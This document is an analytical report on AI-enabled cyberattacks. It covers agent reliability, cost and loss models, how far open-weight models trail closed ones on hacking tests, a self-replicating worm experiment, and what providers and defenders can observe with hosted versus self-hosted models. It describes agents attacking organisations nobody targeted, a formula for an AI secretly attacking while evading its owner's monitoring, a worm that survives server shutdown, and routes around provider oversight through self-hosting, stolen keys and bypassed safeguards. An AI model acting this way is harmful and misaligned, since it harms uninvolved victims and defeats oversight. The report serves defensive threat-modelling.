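Defenders could also respond faster by letting software act on alerts, but they have more to lose from a mistake than attackers do, because an agent that crashes a server causes an outage at their own company. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, considers the issue more a matter of organisational politics than of technology. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that he expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defence may struggle to keep up.

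Continuing an attack after repeated failures used to take a skilled person's time, but now it takes tokens. *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the agents in Vapor Panda's campaign switched to another approach when one failed. Defenders can no longer count on an attacker getting bored, so the obscurity of a weakness that takes 200 dull attempts to find protects them less than it did.

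But a token budget can run out, and defenders can make it run out sooner. In November the NCSC recommended placing decoys where no legitimate user would go, partly to use up an agent's time and attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. An agent that can make 100 attempts at a step with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of getting past it, but only a 39% chance if decoys absorb half the attempts. Decoys use up less of a reliable agent's budget, because it needs fewer attempts, but touching one still reveals the agent's presence.

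### Agents that go beyond their target

Losing human supervision also removes a limit on whom an attack harms. An operator who steps in 3.2 times per attack has several chances to notice that the agent has entered the wrong network. At a step success rate of 99%, one person can run ten times as many attacks, but the agent finishes 72% of 32-step attacks without anyone having to look.

In one of the campaigns Check Point studied, ARTEX agents identified a supply-chain compromise by themselves and carried it out. This kind of attack tampers with something other organisations depend on, so the damage can spread beyond the first victim. Spider's Web reports that in the cryptocurrency campaign, the operator let the agents look for further victims when the first attempts brought in no money. The Hugging Face breach is the extreme case, because the company running the agents had not wanted them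 to attack any real organisation.

In Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that attackers can't let an agent run unattended, because its operator may face arrest if it scans the wrong target or leaves evidence. That is a good reason for a careful criminal to keep watch. But operators using ARTEX did let their agents run unattended, and they were careless enough to leave their own databases open. The threat of arrest is also weak for someone who works for a state or lives where the police won't pursue the case.

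An AI agent can attack an organisation that no one chose as a target. A link to a supplier, a customer or a company with similar software may be enough. The operator may not know about the attack, so the agent continues until it succeeds, exhausts its budget or loses its access.

### Estimating time and money

A simple formula estimates how long an advanced AI system would need for an operation on the scale of a state intelligence service:

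time = workload / (number of copies × speed × share of actions spent on the attack)

The workload is measured in hours of skilled human labour, and speed is relative to a person's. The last term represents oversight when an AI system attacks secretly while doing its owner's work. Closer monitoring by the owner reduces the share of its actions that the system can devote to the attack without being caught.

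This example assumes that an attack on a government department takes 10,000 hours of human work, which is a rough minimum. A hundred copies of an agent working at five times human speed, with 1% of their actions going to the attack, would need 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks. If the owner allows only ten copies and watches closely enough to reduce the share to 0.1%, the attack would take about 23 years. But agents that a criminal runs for this purpose don't need to hide the attack from their owner, so 100% of their actions can go to it, and a hundred copies would need only 20 hours.

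The formula doesn't account for failure, so its estimate of 20 hours is far too low for today's agents. If nine-tenths of their work goes into failed attempts, the operation takes 200 hours. The formula also assumes that any number of copies can divide the work evenly. But large operations involve some waiting, for instance for customers to install a software update that the attackers have tampered with, and more copies don't shorten that. As agents become more reliable, waiting and detection will limit such operations more than labour does.

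*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of expected annual financial losses from attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The chance of success is the product of separate success rates for each relevant ATT&CK goal.

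Their worked example is ransomware against small companies, without significant help from AI:

10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 6.4% × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

To estimate what AI adds, Murray and colleagues asked experts how each input would change if attackers had a model able to solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks. Nine human experts did this for the ransomware example. For all nine scenarios, the team also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five different experts.

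With the best AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. They rose further with a hypothetical model that could solve every benchmark task. In the ransomware example, the simulated experts' most likely number of groups rose from 10 to 12 with the 2025 AI and to 18 with the hypothetical model. Multiplying their most likely rates for each stage gives a chance of success of about 11% with the 2025 AI and 14% with the hypothetical model. With the other inputs unchanged, annual losses would be roughly twice the baseline with the 2025 AI and four times the baseline with the hypothetical model.

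These multiples are only a rough guide. Murray and colleagues warn against combining most likely values like this, and the simulated experts' range for the number of groups with 2025's AI was 4 to 58. The human experts expected much larger increases in total risk, some more than ten times as large. In the two scenarios where losses fell, they did so partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline. Murray and colleagues also advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

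Later events fit the model worst on the number of attempts. This input was not the largest source of change in any scenario, and the simulated experts mentioned the risk of detection by police and a lack of infrastructure. Yet Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days, as many as a ransomware group in the example attacks targeted in a year. A spying campaign may not be typical of ransomware, but an assessor who reuses the model should start by raising this input. The model also leaves out improvements in defences, which would reduce the losses.

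A threat model needs to distinguish the attacker's income from the victim's loss. On average, a successful attack brings the attacking group $165,000 in ransom and costs the victim another $650,000 in recovery. At $85 a run, the ransom would cover the cost of the models even if only one attempt in about 1,900 succeeded. For attacks this lucrative, greater reliability mainly saves labour, since the price of a run was never the obstacle.

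### A break with the past, or the same attacks made cheaper

In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman called the Hugging Face incident "a watershed moment for cybersecurity". The agents got in by combining previously unknown flaws with leaked passwords. Brockman expects typical attackers to be able to do similar things within months. AISI's results on Zero Energy support this view, because the agents there worked out techniques for themselves.

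According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), the NCSC found that the weaknesses exploited in the autumn attacks were not new and that the tools gave attackers nothing that ordinary attackers lacked. The attacks differed from earlier ones in their speed, persistence and low cost. In its 2025 assessment, the agency had expected the most significant development to come from AI-assisted research into software flaws, but the harnesses used that autumn mostly found default passwords, leaked credentials and careless configuration.

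Brockman is writing about hundreds of copies of a leading company's models, while the NCSC is describing cheap models in a free harness. The two accounts agree more than their tone suggests, since Brockman calls the gaps that AI exploits "longstanding". His company sells tools for closing those gaps, which is a reason to discount his urgency a little, but the breach is well documented.

The claim of "no new powers" is also true only of attackers as a group. A skilled team could always do what ARTEX does, but a person who couldn't write an exploit last year and can now direct an agent to write one has gained a new power, as has a group that could attack ten companies a month and can now attack 200. If a small network becomes worth attacking for the first time, that may be as large a change for its owner as a new kind of exploit.

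For an organisation with unpatched servers or reused passwords, both readings lead to the same priorities. The priorities differ once an organisation has fixed these problems. If the NCSC's description continues to hold, agents will mostly pass it by, however fast they become. If Brockman is right, some agents will get in through flaws nobody knew about, and the organisation will depend on noticing them quickly. Banks and ministries should plan for this now, because attackers would pay for the strongest model available to target them. A small firm would gain more from spending the same money on basics such as patching and unique passwords.

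## Judging how small a capable model can be

The hardware an attack needs limits who can launch one without using a provider's service. A model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, must fit in the memory of the machine that runs it. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a common compressed format, it would fill the memory of 35 data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. A model with 27 billion parameters fits on one of those GPUs, and a model with 8 billion fits on many laptops.

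### Large open-weight models

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, provides the most direct evidence on large models. It measures how far open-weight models lag, meaning how much earlier a closed model (one whose developer keeps the parameters private) reached the same level. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

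DeepSeek V4-Pro also lagged further behind on the long attack, The Last Ones, than on narrow tasks. On narrow tasks it matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the strongest models even when it came out. So "4 to 7 months" fairly describes GLM-5.2's lag but is too short for V4-Pro's on long attacks.

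The product rule predicts a wider gap on longer attacks. AISI is more cautious, because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks and can't tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or failed to sustain a long plan. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise found the model strongest on bounded technical tasks.

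Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, found a similar pattern in November when it had models attack two simulated company networks. The longer, harder attack required breaking into one company to reach another. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a WIRED report, a DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives and OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met 81%. On the harder network, DeepSeek's model met 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's met 27. The 73% and 81% are averages over the two tests, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. If both tests counted equally, DeepSeek's model met about 78% of the objectives on the easier network and OpenAI's met about 75%, so OpenAI's whole lead came from the harder attack.

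The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, reached a similar estimate of the lag on short tasks. It found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). But a lag measured in months can mean a large difference in ability if the leading models have just improved quickly. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Claude Mythos Preview 57%. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, so that model's scores apply to a self-hosted copy.

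Kimi K3 followed on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 runs and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

A closed model first completed this range in April, which suggests a lag of only three months. That figure depends on Kimi K3's one success in 10 runs, which is compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. Its other nine runs averaged about 15 steps, slightly fewer than the 16 that Opus 4.6 averaged without ever finishing. The ExploitBench results also suggest a larger gap. Kimi K3 scored 32% and never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which the strongest models did in 20 of 41 tasks.

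The next leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, in August. Z.ai held back the model's parameters for two weeks because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. But Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it was 6 to 7 months behind the closed models on a combined index of cyber tests. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, so its CyberGym score probably overstates its overall cyber ability.

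GLM-5.3 is also much smaller than its predecessor, GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports 320 billion parameters for GLM-5.3, while Irregular reports 750 billion for GLM-5.2. At one byte per parameter, the minimum number of GPUs needed to hold the model fell from ten to four within about two months, yet the smaller model is better at hacking. An assessor therefore can't assume that models of a given size will always have the same capabilities.

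None of these results establishes how open-weight models would do on a hardened network. AISI warned in July that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. The closed models have since advanced again, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results only for OpenAI's models.

### What low prices buy

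The open-weight models that AISI tested cost less to run than Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. At advertised prices, a run with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

Those prices are for the developers' own hosted services. Someone who runs V4-Pro privately has to pay for the hardware, even when it is idle. An attacker may therefore have to pay more for greater privacy.

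XBOW, which sells automated security testing, argues that cheaper models can make up for lower ability because their low price lets users run them for longer. Its *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) covers models it tested between January and July in several price categories, including GLM-5.2, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and xAI's Grok 4.5. According to CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, mid-priced models struggled with moderately complex tasks six months earlier and can now mostly complete them. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, said that with more time, cheap models "come from behind and leapfrog the big frontier model".

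If a strong model completes 70% of its runs and a cheap one completes 10%, the cheap model needs seven times as many runs per success, so it is the better buy only if a run costs less than a seventh as much. GLM-5.2 costs more than half as much as Opus 4.6, so it would have to be more than half as reliable to be the better buy. In the Vals tests, an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model. At those prices, DeepSeek could cost less per success even if its completion rate were only a sixth to a twenty-third of the OpenAI model's.

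More runs don't help if the attack requires a step that the model can never pass. One Opus run costs as much as 71 V4-Pro runs. If each V4-Pro run had an independent 1% chance of finishing The Last Ones, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one of the 71 succeeded. But if V4-Pro always gets stuck at the same step, all 71 would fail. Ziegler's argument is therefore strongest for mass attacks, where the attacker can move on to another target.

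XBOW's evidence for the cheaper models is also weaker than the headline suggests. The only success figures CyberScoop gives for XBOW's tests are for two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5, which missed 10% of vulnerabilities, and GPT-5, which missed 40%. XBOW's *The Rise of Affordable Models* explains that the company runs models inside its own testing system, so its results measure the model and that system together. XBOW also gains customers if people believe that cheap models are dangerous.

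The models CyberScoop calls "smaller" have a lower price in common, rather than a small size. Several are closed models that run only on their developers' servers, and GLM-5.2 needs at least ten data-centre GPUs. XBOW's results are a reason to expect more attacks by people with little money, but they don't show whether a model on a private desktop could do the same.

### Models that fit on one GPU

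The most substantial test of a single-GPU model is the worm built by Guan and colleagues. They used an open-weight model from 2025, compressed to fit on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and gave it no extra training. A GPU of that size is data-centre or high-end workstation hardware, far beyond what an ordinary laptop has.

The researchers released the worm from one machine on an isolated network with 33 others, including Linux and Windows machines and small embedded devices. They repeated this 15 times and let each run continue for seven days without human help. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The copies made further copies, up to seven generations from the first machine.

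According to the preprint, the worm exploited 73.8% of the network on average, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The higher figure seems to be the share of the 31.3 identified vulnerabilities, since 23.1 divided by 31.3 is 73.8%. The researchers checked the machines directly instead of using the agent's reports, which makes the counts more trustworthy than most claims about what agents have achieved.

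Single attempts were much less reliable. The agent identified the right vulnerability in 82% of attempts, but only 44% of attempts to exploit one succeeded. Once it controlled a machine, it copied itself 88% of the time. The worm spread widely because its copies kept retrying machines that earlier attempts had failed to take. If retries were independent, four attempts with a 44% chance would take 90% of machines. After a week of retrying, the worm had taken only 70% on average, so some machines were evidently much harder for this model than others.

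The network was easy to attack. Every machine had at least one planted vulnerability, none had endpoint protection, and nobody responded to the intrusion. Every machine could also reach every other, so the worm could leave a difficult machine and attack an easier one. Guan and colleagues describe this layout as a worst case for the defender.

This layout makes the experiment a test of many short attacks rather than one long one. Suppose an attacker has to take over five machines in a fixed order to reach a database. If the agent had a 44% chance of taking over each machine and couldn't retry, it would reach the database 1.6% of the time. Three independent tries per machine would raise that to 38%, but the worm's retries weren't independent. The experiment therefore shows that a single-GPU model can spread through a neglected, open network, but it didn't test whether the model could finish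 The Last Ones.

In the main experiment, the worm also ran partly on hardware it hadn't stolen. Five of the 33 machines represented computers with a GPU, but the researchers had too few GPUs to equip them all in parallel runs, so the agents sent their queries to a shared pool. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the worm spread faster. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm installed a working copy of its model in 22 of 32 attempts. A small company may have no such GPU, in which case the worm would depend on computers elsewhere.

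The worm also spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network because it had to query the model hundreds of times for each target. A team that checks its alerts every working day would have had several chances to stop it.

### What the harness supplies

Guan and colleagues attribute much of the worm's success to the technical facts their harness looked up for the model. For example, a small model may correctly identify the kind of flaw a website has but not know the exact command that exploits it. The harness also kept the model to one stage of the attack at a time.

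Three extra machines were a good test of this claim because their flaws became public only after the model's training ended, so the model couldn't have learned about them during training. The harness gave the agent public descriptions of the flaws, and the agent gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). It did at least as well as on the other machines.

The other results are weaker support. All 15 main runs used the complete harness, so they don't measure how much each part contributed. In two-thirds of the failed exploitation attempts, the agent identified the vulnerability and chose a suitable technique, but failed because its code or commands were faulty. The harness's guidance was often not enough for the model to carry out the technique correctly.

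Relying on a harness shifts some of the difficulty from hardware to software. A team of specialists built this harness, so an attacker with one GPU but no comparable software shouldn't expect the same results. This will matter less if free attack harnesses such as ARTEX come to support small models as well.

The researchers deliberately left out features for concealment, resisting removal and keeping access, and they didn't let the worm use stolen accounts for commercial AI services. They also withheld the code, much of the harness's design and its tools from the published version. This protects the public but means outsiders can't yet repeat the experiment. The preprint was still under peer review when they released it.

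The results of a second study, from May 2026, are easier to compare across model sizes. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could break into a server and set up a working copy of an open-weight model there. The targets were easy, with one flaw each and no defences.

| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Successful runs, excluding refusals |
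|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, older version | 35 billion | 1 | 0 of 25 |
| Open-weight, newer version | 35 billion | 1 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Open-weight | 27 billion | 1 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Open-weight | 122 billion | 2 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Not published | Hosted | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not published | Hosted | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The smallest of the four open-weight models did best. With samples this small, its lead over the largest could be chance, but more parameters did not appear to help. The 27-billion-parameter model, which runs on one GPU, also matched GPT-5.4. However, Opus 4.6 succeeded more than twice as often on the same task, and stronger hosted models have come out since.

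### Laptops and embedded devices

*Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that used a model with 8 billion parameters and ran on ordinary consumer hardware. The agent attacked a practice machine that was deliberately made vulnerable for teaching. Across three runs, it made 55 attempts to gain control of the machine, each through a single service, and succeeded in 6 (10.9%).

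The agent got those 6 successes by breaking in through the same two services in each of three runs. It failed at all the other services. In both cases, the scan results pointed to a single obvious action. One of the two services gave full control of the machine to anyone who connected.

The model may have contributed even less. Ordinary software scanned the machine and ranked the services before the model saw them, with the open connection at the top. You et al. acknowledge that a fixed script working down this list might have done equally well, but they didn't test one. The practice machine has also been popular with students for years, so the model may have memorised published solutions.

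The agent failed at the same services every time, so more attempts on this machine would probably have gained nothing. This weakens the argument by You et al. that a success rate of one in ten is still dangerous when attempts cost almost nothing, which would be a good one if the agent failed at random. Across many organisations, the agent would find only those with an equally obvious weakness, and attackers can already find these with older scanning tools.

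Even smaller models might fit inside malware. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The models had to write two short programs that an intruder might use after breaking in. One listed the files on a computer, which is also an ordinary programming exercise, and the other allowed remote access.

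No model with fewer than 300 million parameters wrote a working file-listing or remote-access program. Given a plain description of the task, the three largest models wrote a working file-listing program in Python on 14% to 25% of first tries, and a working remote-access program on 0% to 5%. They did worse in Lua, which appears less often in training data.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model's chance of producing at least one working Python program in five tries ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how the task was worded. It did best when the researchers had already broken the task into steps, so a person had done most of the planning. Breaking the task into steps made a model a third of its size worse at most tasks.

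These tests provide little evidence about whether the models could carry out a whole intrusion, because the models didn't have to find a target, break in, interpret a network or decide what to do next. Hortea and colleagues also ran them on a server GPU, so the study doesn't show that a router or a camera could run them fast enough to be useful. The researchers conclude that such models aren't yet reliable enough to replace the logic malware authors write by hand.

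The claim that a laptop is now enough for a multi-stage attack is therefore unproven. An expensive laptop can hold a compressed model with 27 billion parameters, about the size of the one that succeeded in the self-replication study. But the model in that study ran on a data-centre GPU, and the worm needed days even on similar hardware. A laptop would be slower, and heavier compression might cause more mistakes. Someone would have to run a whole attack on a laptop to test the claim.

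### Why small models fail on long attacks

The studies of small models describe similar failures. In one, the agent loses track of passwords and other details, because a small model can read less text at once and is worse at finding earlier details in it. Command output quickly reaches that limit. The agent may also forget which open connection leads to which machine. These errors have little effect in a test of one short task, because the agent has little to remember.

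Small models also repeat failed approaches. In the laptop experiment, the model often proposed the same command in slightly different words after the surrounding software reported that an approach hadn't worked, so retries are of almost no use to an agent like this.

Faulty code was the worm's most common problem in exploiting a machine. Some programs contained simple syntax errors. In other cases, the agent completed the first part of an exploit but failed to use its result in the next. Feedback can help a model correct some of these faults, but in the study of the smallest models, only the one with 1.5 billion parameters benefited much from error messages. Models with 500 million parameters or fewer mostly failed again.

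Small models also misread results. The 8-billion-parameter model sometimes interpreted an error message as progress, and the worm's model sometimes identified vulnerabilities that didn't exist.

A better harness can reduce some of these failures more easily than others. It can store a password, block a command that has already failed and check whether the agent has the access it reports. Guan and colleagues built in all three kinds of help. Writing correct code for an unfamiliar system depends more on the model itself. If writing such code is the main remaining obstacle, ordinary progress in programming ability will make small models better attackers even if nobody trains them to hack.

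Repetition gives defenders an advantage because it is easy to see. You et al. found that simple software could detect their agent's loops and repeated commands in its record of actions. They didn't test whether a victim's monitoring would detect the same pattern among ordinary activity, and a better model would repeat itself less.

### What the tests support at each size

| Size of model | Hardware | Most demanding result | Setting |
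|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of billions of parameters or more | Several to dozens of data-centre GPUs | One complete 32-step attack in ten runs | Simulated company network, planted route, no defenders |
| About 27 to 35 billion | One data-centre GPU | Break-in and a working copy of the model in up to a third of runs | Single easy servers, no defenders |
| Single-GPU model of unstated size, with a specialised harness | One data-centre GPU, repeated on further machines | Administrator rights on 23.1 of 33 machines in a week | Open network, every machine vulnerable, no defenders |
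| 8 billion | Ordinary consumer hardware | Control through the same two services in each of three runs | One old practice machine |
| 360 million to 1.5 billion | Small enough for a laptop, but tested on a server GPU | Short working programs, some only with detailed instructions | Programming tests, no network |
| Under 300 million | Small enough for some embedded devices, but tested on a server GPU | No working programs | Programming tests, no network |

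An organisation writing a threat model now should assume that an attacker with one data-centre GPU and good software could spread through its internal machines if they are unpatched and can all reach one another. It has much less reason to plan for an agent that runs entirely on a stolen laptop or an infected camera. An embedded device can still pass on an attack that a larger computer directs, as happened with the worm.

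The minimum size of a capable model is likely to fall. In the self-replication study, the older 35-billion-parameter model never succeeded, while its successor of the same size succeeded in 13% of runs. That difference could be chance, but it is consistent with the drop in size from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. A security lead could therefore decide in advance which result would change the plan. A good choice would be a single-GPU model finishing The Last Ones in several of ten runs, because it couldn't do that just by moving between easy machines.

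## Comparing what can be monitored in hosted and self-hosted models

In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Travis Lanham, technology chief of the security company Armadin, says an attacker could run GLM-5.2 locally and "operate with zero visibility to any provider or defender". He is right that the provider would see nothing, but a defender could still see the agent's activity, because the agent has to act on the defender's machines wherever its model runs. How much the move to self-hosting matters depends on what providers and defenders could see before and how well they used that information.

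### One attack followed through three models

Suppose the attacker in the earlier example, who steals a mid-sized firm's customer database, runs a harness on a rented server and connects it to a hosted model.

A hosted model's provider sees the most. It knows the account, the payment method and the address the requests come from, and it receives the text of every request. Since the harness feeds the output of each command back to the model, that text can include the names of the firm's machines, stolen passwords and the agent's plans. The provider can also compare sessions, which can help it detect an attacker who splits a campaign into small tasks that look harmless individually, as GTG-1002 did. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards and investigators had identified them.

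The cloud company that rents out the server knows its customer and can see how much traffic the server sends, and where. For example, TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reports that attackers used Alibaba's cloud to run AntiFox, a tool derived from ARTEX. Network operators see which addresses connect and when, but encryption usually hides the content. The attacked firm sees logins, commands and file access on its own systems, but not on those of the agent's other victims. Outsiders who scan the internet may find the harness, as they did with the exposed ARTEX control panels.

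The same applies to an open-weight model when a company hosts it. DeepSeek can see what an attacker does on its own service, just as OpenAI can with ChatGPT. If another company hosts the model, that company can see this instead. The host may not use what it sees or warn the victims, though. The hacker in Unit 42's case used DeepSeek's service, but the investigators learned of the attacks from the hacker's own exposed server.

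If an attacker runs a large open-weight model on rented GPUs, no model provider receives the requests. According to AISI, the developer also can never improve the safeguards on released copies or withdraw them. But the cloud company still has records of the customer, the payment and the large amount of hardware rented, which for Kimi K3 is about 35 data-centre GPUs. An attacker who buys the hardware instead leaves records with the seller and uses a lot of electricity. Such records can help an investigator who already has a name or an address, but they don't reveal an attack.

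If a single-GPU model is enough, the attacker can keep everything on one privately owned machine. There may be no cloud customer to look up, and many engineers, researchers and film studios buy similar machines. The network operator sees no traffic between harness and model, though it still carries the attack traffic. The firm can see as much as before.

| Observer | Hosted model | Large self-hosted model | Single-GPU model on the attacker's machine |
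|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Account, payment, requests, patterns across sessions | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cloud company or hardware seller | A rented server for the harness | Rental or purchase of several to dozens of data-centre GPUs | At most one ordinary-looking purchase |
| Network operator | Connections to the provider and the target | Connections to the target, and to the model if it runs elsewhere | Connections to the target |
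| Target | The agent's actions on its systems | The same | The same |
| Who can switch the model off | The provider | The cloud company, if the hardware is rented | Only someone who gets control of the machine |

The entries for cloud companies, sellers and network operators are inferences from how these systems work, not measurements of how often their records lead to an attacker.

### Why size matters apart from openness

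Once a model's parameters are published, people can run it without the provider monitoring them. How much other records narrow the search for attackers then depends on the model's size, because larger models need more GPUs. Suppose 100 attackers are among 10,000 customers who rent large GPU clusters, and a check flags 99% of attackers and 1% of everyone else. It flags 99 attackers and 99 innocent customers, so half of the flagged customers are attackers. If the 100 attackers are instead among a million people who each own a single GPU, the check flags 99 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people.

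These numbers are invented, but there really are many ordinary users. Guan and colleagues write that the two classes of GPU they used for their worm have shipped in the millions over the past four years, to cloud providers, research clusters and companies. If an equally capable model could run on a home computer, there would be even more ordinary users.

Hardware records become less useful as models shrink, even if nobody publishes a more capable model. GLM-5.3 needs about four data-centre GPUs, down from ten for GLM-5.2. Buying ten might attract attention, but four is closer to what many small companies buy.

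Tracing an attack to a particular model is also harder when the model is self-hosted. De Gregorio (2025) points out in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that a private user can disable any watermark (a hidden pattern that identifies a model's output) and that no outside party keeps a record of use. This is a bigger problem for researchers who want to know which models attackers prefer than for a victim, who can remove an intruder without knowing which model it used.

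Claims that a criminal tool runs independently of commercial providers need checking, because sellers have a reason to advertise privacy they can't deliver. De Gregorio cites Xanthorox, a product sold on criminal forums, as a model made to run on private infrastructure. But in February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Xanthorox relied on commercial models whose safeguards its makers had bypassed. The providers of those models could therefore still see its requests.

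### Agents that run on their victims' machines

The worm built by Guan and colleagues also doesn't need the attacker's own machine. If one of the GPU machines that run its model goes down, the copies that depend on it switch to another, so a provider, a court or the police couldn't stop the worm by shutting down a single server. Cleaning only some of the machines isn't enough either, because the surviving copies can infect them again.

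Some infected machines matter more than others, even with "no single point of control". Only five of the 33 machines in the main experiment represented computers with a GPU. In a network like that, a defender who isolated those five and blocked connections to model servers elsewhere would leave the other copies unable to plan. Guan and colleagues didn't test this response, and it would be harder in a company with hundreds of GPUs. Still, depending on machines with GPUs is a weakness that older worms didn't have, because they carried their instructions with them.

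Running the model on the victim's hardware also leaves evidence that a remote model wouldn't. The machine's owner may notice the tens of gigabytes of model files that have to be copied onto it, or a GPU working at night when it is normally idle.

In known cases, attackers have put models on cloud machines rather than spreading them with a worm. ynet's *גוגל* reports Google's finding that UNC6508, a Chinese espionage group, breaks into organisations' cloud accounts and installs open models there, where the monitoring on commercial services doesn't cover them. The group doesn't pay for the computing power, but the cloud company has records of the hardware and the victim receives the bill.

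@IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes another intrusion that left a trail of this kind. The intruder entered a company's Google Cloud account with a token that a developer had exposed by mistake, asked for a higher GPU allowance and started several large machines. The intruder also created a service account with editing rights and changed the firewall. The account's owner can review each of these administrative events, and a request for more GPUs is unusual in a company that doesn't train or run models.

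### Stolen access to hosted models

Many attackers steal a company's access to a hosted model instead of paying for access or running their own model, a practice security firms call LLMjacking. The provider still receives every request, but the account, payment details and contact person are the victim's. Symantec's researchers, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, note that attackers gain anonymity, avoid bans on their own accounts and shift the cost to someone else.

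A resale market makes the provider's records even harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes Jet Night, a service that sells supposedly unlimited access to leading models for about $60 a month. One supplier of stolen keys for the service made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, or about 17 a second, and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. The calls appeared to come from one customer.

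*Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam) reports that CrowdStrike investigated a faster burst in May 2026. An intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests through a company's account in two minutes before the service's rate limit slowed the traffic. Many of the requests seemed to come from a reseller's customers. If so, the provider would see many people's work mixed together under one company's name.

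Conversely, one campaign can appear under many customers' names. The ARTEX agents that paid for their work with stolen keys drew them from a shared pool, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. Either way, stolen access does the most damage to the provider's ability to connect sessions, which no other observer can replace. The provider can still examine the text of each request.

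Heavy abuse is easy to notice because it shows up on someone's bill. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig said in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that two billion tokens a day may show up as a spike, while lighter use may go unseen. A single intrusion is light use by this standard. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, about 0.3% of a $50,000 monthly bill for models. Spending alerts are therefore much more likely to catch resellers than a single buyer's attack.

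When a provider acts, the interruption may be short. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, says some sellers promise free replacement credentials if a provider blocks the original account. Jet Night has still had several outages, probably because victims found the break-ins and cancelled their keys.

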